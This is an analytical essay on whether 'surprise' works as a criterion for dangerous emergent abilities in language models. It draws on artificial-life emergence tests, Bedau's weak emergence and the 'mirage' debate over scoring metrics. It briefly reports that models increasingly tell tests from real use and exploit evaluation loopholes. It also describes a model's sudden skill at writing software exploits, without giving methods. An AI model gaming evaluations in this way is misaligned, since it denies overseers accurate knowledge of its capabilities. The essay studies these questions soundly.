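# Whether surprise is a usable criterion for dangerous new capabilities in AI

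## The proposal to treat unforeseen abilities as dangerous

Developers train modern AI systems on large quantities of data rather than specifying each ability in advance, and sometimes tests or users reveal an ability that nobody on the development team expected. Some writers on AI risk hold that an unforeseen ability deserves more worry than a planned one, and that the failure to foresee it is itself a warning. The idea has roots in research on artificial life in the late 1990s, and it entered AI policy in the early 2020s together with the word "emergent". Whether evaluators can use surprise to separate worrying abilities from the ordinary results of training depends on what counts as surprise and how surprise relates to danger.

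### Training, scale and evaluation

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm called backpropagation gradually adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The remaining error is called the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward its good outputs and penalise its bad ones.

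Programmers specify how a neural network learns, but what it learns comes from the data. They do not enter facts such as "apples grow on trees", an example from an explainer on emergence by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The abilities of a new model are therefore "discovered, not designed".

Scale is the amount of computing power, data and parameters that go into a model. As scale grows, the loss falls smoothly and predictably, while scores on particular tasks change less regularly. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters that developers save partway through training and can test like a finished model. Researchers can therefore see when an ability appears by comparing models of different scale or successive checkpoints from a single training run.

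A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. A capability is therefore something a model can do at a stated level of success under stated test conditions. These conditions include elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that evaluators use to bring out an ability. CSET notes that merely asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics without any further training. An evaluation can thus show that a model has an ability, but it generally cannot show that the model lacks one. An unexpected result may mean that the new model really differs from its predecessors, or that the testers found a better way to elicit the ability.

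### Definition, alarm or evidence of ignorance

In a test, surprise is the gap between what a named observer expected, given stated information, and what that observer then found. The proposal to use it has three versions that differ in strength, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

The strongest version of the proposal defines dangerous abilities as the unforeseen ones. Few people state it so plainly, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) comes close. It proposes regulating "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models with broad training whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Its focus on "dangerous, emergent capabilities" excludes narrow models, even sufficiently dangerous ones. A model optimised to find toxic compounds leads to harms that are intended or at least foreseen, so the paper would cover it with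 more targeted rules. This is a reasonable division of labour between regulators, but it would fail as an account of which abilities are dangerous. The paper itself includes a counterexample, in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for maximally toxic molecules and got over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That ability was dangerous even though the researchers had deliberately sought it.

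Under a weaker version of the proposal, developers would test a model further whenever they discovered an unforeseen ability, without assuming that the ability was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues recommend something close to this when they ask developers to repeat their risk assessments and update their safeguards after significant new information about a deployed model's capabilities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on how structure forms inside networks during training, gives the usual reason for further testing. A model that gains a dangerous skill suddenly and unexpectedly is much harder to manage than one whose abilities develop predictably, because nobody has had time to prepare safeguards. This argument shows that surprise makes a dangerous ability worse, but it doesn't establish whether surprising abilities are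 more likely than others to be dangerous.

In the most modest version of the proposal, surprise is evidence about the developers. If they failed to foresee one ability, they understand their system less well than they thought, and it may have other abilities they have not foreseen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. On this reading, a harmless surprise is as strong evidence as a harmful one. Both are weaker evidence the more often developers are surprised, and if every new model surprises them in some way, one more surprise adds little.

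### The test from artificial life

Artificial life researchers build systems out of simple parts, in software or in robots, and watch for lifelike behaviour. By the late 1990s some of them thought their colleagues were calling too many things emergent. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) proposed a remedy modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They asked when an informed observer may call something emergent, rather than trying to define emergence.

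Their test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person, and it has three clauses. The design clause requires that the designer built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1. The observation clause requires that the observer knows this design fully but describes the whole running system's behaviour in a language L2. The surprise clause requires that L1 and L2 differ, and that it is not obvious to the observer how the interactions described in L1 cause the behaviour described in L2.

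One of their cases is Langton's ant, a simulated insect on a grid of black and white cells. When the ant lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. L1 describes these moves. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant starts laying a repeating track of fixed width that continues indefinitely, which observers call a "highway", a word of L2. Someone who knows both rules still cannot see from them why a highway should appear, so the ant passes the test.

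Ronald and colleagues knew that people are easily surprised, so their test depends on how well the surprise survives reflection, that is, how hard the observer has to work to get from the rules to the behaviour. This puts it close to weak emergence, the philosopher Mark Bedau's term for a large-scale property that follows from a system's rules but can be derived only by simulating the system. The test therefore mostly detects a failure to explain behaviour rather than a failure to predict it. An observer who has run the ant before can predict the highway without being able to explain it from the rules. Ronald and colleagues note that anyone who thinks of emergence as a departure from an observer's model would want to document expectations beforehand, and that the test might then read "Design (Expectations), Observation, Surprise", but they did not develop the idea further.

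Two of the three authors, Ronald and Sipper (2000), later distinguished "unsurprise", "unsurprising surprise" and "surprising surprise" in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, illustrating them with invented engineering jobs. A motel assembled from prefabricated rooms should yield unsurprise, since the engineer has a theory of how such buildings behave. A neural network that recognises faces yields unsurprising surprise, because its designer expects it to work but cannot explain why in terms of neurons and weights. Surprising surprise leaves the observer utterly taken aback, and in engineering it is almost always nasty. In their example, a face scanner scores 98.5% in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at city hall, where the lighting is different. The scanner does less than anyone expected, whereas the later worry about AI is mostly about systems that do more.

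In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, a companion paper on robots, Ronald and Sipper (2001) moved from diagnosing emergence to recommending how to respond to it. They argued that engineers trust classical methods because these rest on theories whose limits they know. Emergent methods have no such known limits, so confidence in them can come only from testing. They concluded that a company should stringently review its testing of any technology diagnosed as emergent before it signs off on a product. This set out in full the proposal to treat surprise as an alarm, two decades before language models made it topical.

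The proposal has a defect that Ronald and Sipper partly conceded. All neural-network classifiers pass their test, and they admitted that any solution to a complex and vaguely specified task will pass too. Applied to language models, the test would flag every model and every ability it has. That is a fair reason to test language models more thoroughly than a mail cart that follows a painted line, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide which of a model's many abilities to examine first.

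### How "emergent" reached language models and then policy

CSET points out that in the older sense of "emergent", everything a neural network can do is emergent, because its designers specify only its simple structure and its training algorithm. Between 2021 and 2022, a handful of papers gave the word a narrower meaning. Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, drawing on the 1972 physics essay "More is Different", wrote about qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale. Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, then published the list of examples that made the term famous. They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have, smaller models lack, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not predict. The standard example is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures showing that a model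 with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Researchers continued to use "emergent" in different senses. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, count at least four distinct meanings of "emergent properties" in the literature. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, includes some definitions that stress unpredictable jumps and others that cover whatever a model learns implicitly in pre-training. Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, object to nearly all of these uses. In complexity science, a system is emergent when a new, coarser description of it becomes possible that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Whether the change is abrupt or surprises anyone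 is irrelevant to this definition. Their objection is partly about terminology, but the ambiguity also has a practical effect. Researchers who call an ability "emergent" may mean that performance jumped, that a prediction failed, or that something was true of the training, and readers often cannot tell which.

Policy analysts adopted the term because regulators can prepare only for what somebody expects. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require official approval for frontier models, describes emergent capabilities as unpredictable jumps that are difficult to protect against. Anderljung and colleagues describe an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" with three consequences. Rules that apply only to known users in sensitive sectors will miss a dangerous ability that any user can reach. A developer cannot build safeguards against a harm it has not thought of. And if the model's parameters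 are already public when the ability is discovered, the developer cannot recall them.

Public claims about emergent abilities went to both extremes. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. After a Stanford group showed in 2023 that some of the jumps in ability disappear under a different metric, the science committee of the US House of Representatives declared emergent abilities "debunked". CSET rejects both accounts. Developers do sometimes fail to predict what their models can do, but there is nothing magical about this, because they test for abilities only after training.

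### Five properties that the word runs together

The loose usage conflates five separate properties of an ability. The ability may be a by-product, meaning that training produced it without being aimed at it. It may be unpredicted, which depends on what a particular observer expected. It may be sudden, meaning that performance rises sharply with scale, training steps or calendar time. It may be new, meaning that earlier models lacked it, whether or not anyone predicted it. And it may be dangerous, which depends on what people, or the system itself, could do with it.

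None of these implies any other. No programmer gives a model the rule that the verb "bring" takes an object, and nobody is surprised when a new model observes it. The mathematics systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had a new ability, and their developers had aimed straight at it. Among the abilities that appeared suddenly with scale, Anderljung and colleagues list modular arithmetic and unscrambling words, which threaten no one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, writes the most important of these gaps as a formula:

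$$\text{unexpected strategy} \not\Rightarrow \text{unacceptable outcome}$$

A strategy that nobody foresaw may do exactly what the designers wanted in an unfamiliar way, or it may earn a high score by violating a constraint they forgot to write down. The only way to tell which is to examine the behaviour.

A case from 2026 has several of these properties and shows why each is worth checking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report tests of a general-purpose model that their employer, Anthropic, announced on 7 April. The ability was clearly dangerous. On request, the model found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and engineers with no security training left it working overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The ability was a by-product, at least in the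 sense that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" for it. The company attributed it to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, though learning to repair code is closely related to learning to break it. The ability was also sudden, since the previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. It was only partly new, because Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities, though poor at exploiting them.

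Whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was unpredicted is the hardest of the five questions to answer. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but this described one model and was not a forecast about the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI hacking skills since 2023, called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside check against about fifteen benchmarks, found a major advance in exploit development. CSET had used sudden skill at exploiting software flaws as its example of a worrying emergent ability when people were still discussing GPT-4. Informed people therefore foresaw this kind of ability and expected it to improve, but probably did not foresee how large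 the improvement would be. An evaluator could defend either answer about whether the ability was expected, but the exploits themselves made the danger clear.

### What a usable criterion would have to do

Like any warning system, a criterion based on surprise needs to produce few false alarms, meaning warnings where the ability or the danger never arrives. Every false alarm takes up testing time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. People would soon ignore a criterion that flags every neural network, as the artificial-life test does.

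To be usable, the criterion must also miss few dangerous abilities. It misses any that everybody expected and any that nobody thought to measure. The second kind is common enough that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for safety research, refers to unexpected capabilities that often come to light only after deployment.

Different assessors should reach the same verdict on the same facts, but researchers in artificial life have disagreed about which behaviours are emergent. The roboticist Luc Steels built a robot with two simple behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, which together made it follow walls. He judged the wall-following emergent. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can work out the third. They also thought that simulated flocking, a clear case of emergence in 1987, might no longer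 qualify because its wide use in computer graphics had made it unsurprising. Yet neural networks still counted as emergent, although engineers by then used them routinely too. Since experts disagreed even about a robot with two behaviours, assessors will need a firmer criterion than their own surprise to agree about a language model.

The judgment of whether an ability was unforeseen must be hard to manipulate. A developer that wants to avoid having an ability flagged can say afterwards that it expected the result, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold the relevant information. Tests may also miss a dangerous ability because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

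Finally, a criterion has to give a result early enough to act on. Surprise does poorly on this requirement because it occurs only when somebody finds the ability. According to CSET, careful trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks took almost a year to develop and run after the release of GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues note that when Meta announced its LLaMa model in February 2023, it offered the parameters only to approved researchers, but users posted them on public websites within a week.

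## Deciding whose expectation counts

The artificial-life researchers who disagreed about a robot with two behaviours each relied on their own sense of what was obvious. One remedy is to define emergence without mentioning an observer, so that whether an ability is emergent doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Philosophers have attempted this for about a century. In 1925 C. D. Broad tied emergence to properties that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of a system's parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* points out that this criterion was about knowledge, though Broad meant it to mark a condition in the world. The most influential modern attempt is Mark Bedau's weak emergence, which at least one philosopher has since applied to neural networks.

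### A definition with no observer in it

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a macrostate of a system as weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from the system's microdynamic and external conditions, but only by simulation. A macrostate is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of microstates, which are the states of the system's small parts. The microdynamic is the rule that fixes how the microstates change from one moment to the next. The external conditions are the starting arrangement and, in some systems, incoming material or chance events. Simulating the system means applying the microdynamic step by step and seeing whether the macrostate appears.

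Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, compares a pendulum with a pinball machine to show what this excludes. The position of an ideal pendulum at time t is

$$x(t) = A\cos(\omega t)$$

where A is the size of the swing and ω its angular frequency. Anyone with the formula can jump straight to the thousandth swing. Nobody has such a formula for the ball in a pinball machine, so the only way to find out where it will be is to play the round or to compute every bounce in turn. The ball's position is therefore a candidate for weak emergence, and the pendulum's is not.

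Bedau insists that the modal terms in the definition, the words for what can and cannot happen, are "metaphysical, not epistemological". It doesn't matter whether anyone has found a derivation or suspects that one exists. An imaginary calculator with superhuman power would still have to run the simulation, though it would do so faster than a person. Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* placed the idea among "objectivist" approaches, and his *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) defended it against the charge that it only reflects human ignorance.

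### The R pentomino

Bedau's main example comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are predictable without simulation. In a two-by-two block, every cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. A five-cell pattern called a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

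The R pentomino also has five cells, joined edge to edge, and looks no more complicated. It might grow forever, as some patterns do by emitting an endless stream of gliders. After 100 steps it has turned into five blocks, a blinking figure, a glider and some unstable clusters. After 150 steps it has three blocks and two gliders, and is still growing irregularly. At step 1,103 it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to learn this is to run the game. Bedau concludes that the limit on its growth is weakly emergent.

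The first people to run the pattern could not have known how it would end. Anyone who has read the previous paragraph does know, and would be surprised only if the next run ended differently. The outcome is still weakly emergent even though it is no longer surprising, because deriving it from the rule still takes 1,103 steps.

An outcome can also be weakly emergent without surprising the people who were watching for it. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which simulated creatures search for food and pass on their search strategies through genes that mutate. Too little mutation freezes the gene pool and too much keeps it random. Experiments with fixed mutation rates suggested that the best rate lay near the boundary between these two conditions, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau and a colleague reasoned that if the mutation rate could itself evolve, it should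 move to that region, and it did. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's genes at step 333,333, the rate rose and then fell back, as the hypothesis implied. Bedau still counts these patterns as weakly emergent because nobody can derive them from the rules for individual creatures without a simulation.

The definition makes emergence independent of the observer, but an assessor would have difficulty applying it. Bedau concedes that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate has no shorter derivation, and that there may be no such proof. His claim rests on the experience of people who have looked for shortcuts and not found them. Whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact about the system, but an assessor's verdict depends on who has looked and how hard.

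### What happens when the system is a trained network

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies the definition to neural networks. On the natural reading, the system is the training run, the microdynamic is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, the external conditions are the random starting values and the training data, and the macrostate is an ability of the finished model. Havlík suggests that "simulation" is better read here as realisation, since the only way to find out which abilities a training run will produce is to produce them. As evidence that a shortcut would be hard to find, he cites an experiment in which Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the starting values.

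On this reading, nearly everything a model learns is weakly emergent. Nobody can work out from the training algorithm and the data, without doing the training, that a model will write working exploits for a web browser. The same is true of ordinary abilities, such as rhyming or giving the verb "bring" an object. The exceptions are trivial. For example, anyone can see from the design that a model cannot produce a token that is missing from its vocabulary.

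Havlík accepts the result. He objects to definitions that call abilities emergent only if they jump unpredictably with scale, and imagines a world where people had only ever built large models. The abilities and their causes would be the same there, even though nobody would know that small models lack some of them. This is a fair point about what networks are, but it leaves an evaluator with a test that every learned ability passes. Bedau expected the definition to be broad. He grants that a knife's ability to slice bread may well be weakly emergent from its molecules, calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception", and treats finding the interesting cases as a separate task.

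The sensitivity result shows that nobody can foresee the individual parameters of a particular run, but it doesn't rule out foreseeing the resulting model's abilities, because two runs might differ in every parameter and both produce models that can add. Researchers discovered that loss falls smoothly with scale by looking at earlier runs, without deriving it from the training algorithm.

The Game of Life shows the same pattern. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) compared ways of predicting its large-scale behaviour. Simple equations for the whole grid predicted well once he had fitted them to data from past simulations, but a model built up from the rule for single cells failed. Someone who has only records of earlier games may therefore be less surprised than someone who has only the rule, even though the rule determines everything that happens.

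### The dilemma about precision

Bedau's claim that even a perfect calculator would have to run a simulation rests on what the physicist Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to run it. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees much less unpredictability than philosophers have supposed.

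He explains the idea with a colony that starts from one bacterium, where every bacterium divides in two each generation. A program that adds one new bacterium for each existing one performs

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-1} = 2^n - 1$$

additions to reach generation n. A program that simply doubles the total each time needs about n steps, and one that computes 2ⁿ directly needs a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of n. The slow program is thus reducible, because a faster one can announce its result early. An irreducible process would be one with no faster rival. But computer scientists usually rank programs by how their running time grows as n increases without limit, and over short stretches the ranking can be wrong. Tabatabaei Ghomi builds a clumsy version of the doubling program which has the better growth rate and is still slower than the adding program until n reaches about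 ten. Up to that point, the supposedly worse method could predict the better one.

Other precise definitions of irreducibility have similar gaps. No algorithm can tell for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will settle down, but many algorithms could each give the right answer for a large class of patterns. Finding the exact shortest route through 100 towns would take 10⁶² centuries for a computer that used every atom in the universe as a processor, yet ordinary computers quickly find good approximate routes, and an amoeba did so in one experiment. Researchers have also shown that some grid systems that seem irreducible become easy to predict when neighbouring cells are merged into larger blocks, at the expense of losing some detail.

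Irreducibility therefore rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly precise. Tabatabaei Ghomi draws a dilemma from this. If a prediction must be exact and complete, no physical system is predictable and everything is emergent. If a good approximation is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is unpredictable, and whether something counts as unpredictable depends on how good an approximation someone demands.

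Nobody could predict, word for word, how a new language model will answer a thousand questions, even if all it can do is make small talk. By that standard, its small talk is as unforeseen as any skill at hacking. It is much easier to predict whether the model will get more than half of a set of sums right, but someone chose that threshold.

The dilemma is a serious problem for Bedau's project, which was to find emergence in the world, independent of anyone's standards. It is less serious for an evaluator, who can use a somewhat arbitrary standard if it is stated in advance, just as police can enforce a somewhat arbitrary speed limit because drivers know the number beforehand. But an evaluator who leaves the standard unstated can't then treat the verdict as a discovery about the model.

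### Three attempts at repair

Paul Hovda proposed in 2008 that weak emergence comes in degrees, and that a fact is more emergent the more simulation it takes to derive. The R pentomino, which takes 1,103 steps to settle, would then rank far above a pattern that settles after five. Bedau took no position on how to measure weak emergence, but called Hovda's definition the most precise one he knew. However, the amount of simulation depends on the formal language that describes the system and on what counts as one step, a problem that Hovda acknowledged and Tabatabaei Ghomi presses. Different sciences use different formalisms, so nobody could compare amounts across them.

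Units are less of a problem for a trained network, because developers routinely measure training in computing operations. But all of a finished model's abilities came from the same training run, so they all required the same amount of simulation. An evaluator could record how much training the model had received when each ability first appeared. That would rank the abilities, but only by how late they appear. An ability might appear late because it is hard to learn or because the relevant text is rare, and an informed observer could have expected either.

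Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition includes pure noise. A Game of Life grid can pass from one random-looking state to another, and nobody can derive the later state without running the game, but the later state has nothing to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires a weakly emergent macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list. For example, the paper describes a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. The full list takes 144 bits. Berenstain says that naming only the black cells takes 29 bits, which can't be right, because each cell's address takes more than one bit. A code that picks out one arrangement from all those with 28 black cells takes a little over 100 bits, which is still fewer than 144, so the grid is compressible.

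As Berenstain says, this is a very low threshold that excludes only complete randomness. Every ability meets it. "Adds three-digit numbers correctly four times out of five" is much shorter than a list of the model's answers, and the same is true of any skill an evaluator can name. A finer scale would need the length of the shortest possible description, called the Kolmogorov complexity, which no general procedure can compute. Someone must also choose how much inaccuracy a description may contain, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this depended on people's purposes. To avoid that dependence, Berenstain borrows from James Ladyman and Don Ross the requirement that a real pattern extend to cases nobody has observed yet. Evaluators can use this requirement to distinguish a model that can add from one that has memorised the sums on the test. It helps to establish that an ability exists,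 but does not show whether anyone foresaw it.

Krakauer and colleagues call success at a task emergent only if the network has formed a simplified internal model and uses it to perform the task, so that one could explain the behaviour without following every parameter. A program may do nothing until its last line is written, but they would not call its sudden success emergent. They discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, as a possible example of emergence. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. The case is uncertain because another study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

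This condition excludes some abilities without referring to anyone's expectations, so two assessors with good enough tools for examining a network should reach the same answer. However, it sorts abilities by how the network produces them, not by whether they were foreseen or are dangerous. It would include a harmless ability, such as tracking an Othello board internally, and exclude a dangerous one, such as reciting a memorised nerve agent recipe on request.

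### The shifting answer

If definitions without an observer flag nearly everything or measure something else, the alternative is to accept a verdict that depends on the observer. Engineers have objected to this. In *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, Ferris considers a builder who assembles some components and finds that the result has a property nobody expected. A definition based on expectation counts that property as emergent. When a second builder assembles the same components and gets the same property, it no longer counts, because this builder should have known to expect it. Ferris calls this a "creeping boundary" and argues that a useful definition should cover the same cases whatever people know. He proposes calling a characteristic emergent if it arises from assembling the elements and none of them has it alone.

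That boundary is fixed, but it raises the earlier problem again. No single parameter of a language model can translate or add, so all of the model's abilities are emergent in Ferris's sense.

The complaint rules out using expectation to classify properties, but it matters less when the purpose is to record what somebody failed to foresee. Ferris's two builders don't contradict each other, because they knew different things at different times. The answer seems to change only because "unexpected" doesn't specify who expected what, and when. With those details included, "the first builder did not expect this in March" stays true no matter how many people build the thing later.

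### Four things to fix in advance

To reach a stable verdict, an evaluator must first specify whose expectations count. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), the release of ChatGPT surprised many people, including AI researchers, some of whom had thought such abilities were a decade away or impossible. The surprise was widespread, but the people who trained the model may not have shared it. Saying that "experts were surprised" is also too vague, because experts' expectations differ measurably from one another's and from those of AI forecasters.

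The evaluator also has to state what the observer knows, particularly about smaller models' scores and the contents of the training data. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world the training text contains, the weaker any claim that a model's behaviour is emergent. Solving a type of puzzle looks less remarkable to someone who knows that the training data contained thousands of worked solutions. Outsiders usually don't know what the data contained, because developers seldom publish it.

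Information alone does not settle what somebody should have expected, because people do not see every consequence of what they know. Ferris notes that engineers may understand each component and still fail to see what the assembly will do. The evaluator therefore has to limit how much time, computing power and experimentation the observer may use before committing to an expectation. The limit must rule out training the model itself, because an observer who has already run the whole process will never be surprised by the result.

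The last element is the required precision, which is how far the result may lie from the expectation before it counts as a surprise. This needs to be a number because of Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma.

Three-digit addition shows how much these choices matter. Models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Suppose three observers must predict the largest model's score. Ana and Ben know only the two smaller models' scores and may only draw a curve through them, plotting score against the logarithm of model size. Ana draws a straight line. Ben draws an S-shaped (logistic) curve, reasoning that scores must level off before 100%. Chloe may also try the finished large model on fifty sums of her own before the official test.

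| Observer | Information | Effort | Expected score | Surprised by 80%, if errors up to 25 points are allowed? | Surprised, if errors up to 10 points are allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Two smaller models | Straight line | About 32% | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Two smaller models | S-shaped curve | About 99% | No | Yes |
| Chloe | Two smaller models and access to the large one | Fifty trial sums | About 80% | No | Usually not |

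Two data points are too few to support either curve. But Ana and Ben had the same facts and about the same amount of work to do, and with an allowance of 25 points, the model's skill at addition surprises Ana but not Ben. With an allowance of 10 points, it surprises them both, because the model is much better at addition than Ana expected and worse than Ben expected.

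## Choosing a measure on which a jump means something

Ana and Ben were predicting the share of sums that the large model would get entirely right. They could just as well have predicted the share of correct digits, which would have made their curves look quite different. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how much of the apparent suddenness of language models' abilities comes from choices like this one. The models in the early papers are now several generations old, but anyone who wants to call an ability unforeseen still has to choose which measure to plot.

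### The sudden abilities of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the examples that started the argument. When an ability is emergent in the paper's sense, performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

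On a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2·10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved on the same problems only at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with around ten billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

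The thresholds differed between families of models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this. A threshold found in one family is therefore a poor basis for predicting the threshold in another.

Their best evidence of unpredictability is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different architecture. Google later trained the largest PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same basic architecture as GPT-3, and it beat chance.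 Greater scale was enough, although informed people had published a different diagnosis beforehand.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that some of the suddenness came from scoring. If a long answer counts only when every part is right, steady improvement in the parts can go unnoticed. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks using cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell with scale even among small models whose scores were still flat. But they did not think scoring explained everything, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which require no long answer, and on three tasks with written answers the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

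### From right tokens to right answers

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a mathematical argument. They start from the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they suppose that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

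The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct one. Turning this around gives

$$p(N) = e^{-\mathcal{L}(N)} = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then

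$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, since one mistake often leads to another, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of ten tokens it gives these values:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens | Expected right answers on a 100-item test |
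|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 60 |

Every increase of 0.1 in p removes one wrong token, but its effect on accuracy depends on where p starts. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens and adds less than three percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes one and a half and adds almost fifty.

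A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.5, the model answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it scores zero on a 100-item test nine times out of ten. Even at p = 0.6, it scores zero more than half the time. Someone reading the results would conclude that small models lack the ability, although they have a weak form of it that is getting stronger. An evaluator would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer at p = 0.5.

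Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. The usual metric gives a point if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other. On a question with two options, the grade changes from 0 to 1 when that probability moves from 49% to 51%. If this happens on many questions at about the same model scale, the total jumps. The Brier score has no such threshold because it measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

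### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, and scored the same outputs in two ways. When the whole answer had to be right, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped. When they counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved steadily. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies. This is good evidence because the formula predicted all three results, and the jump disappeared when only the scoring changed.

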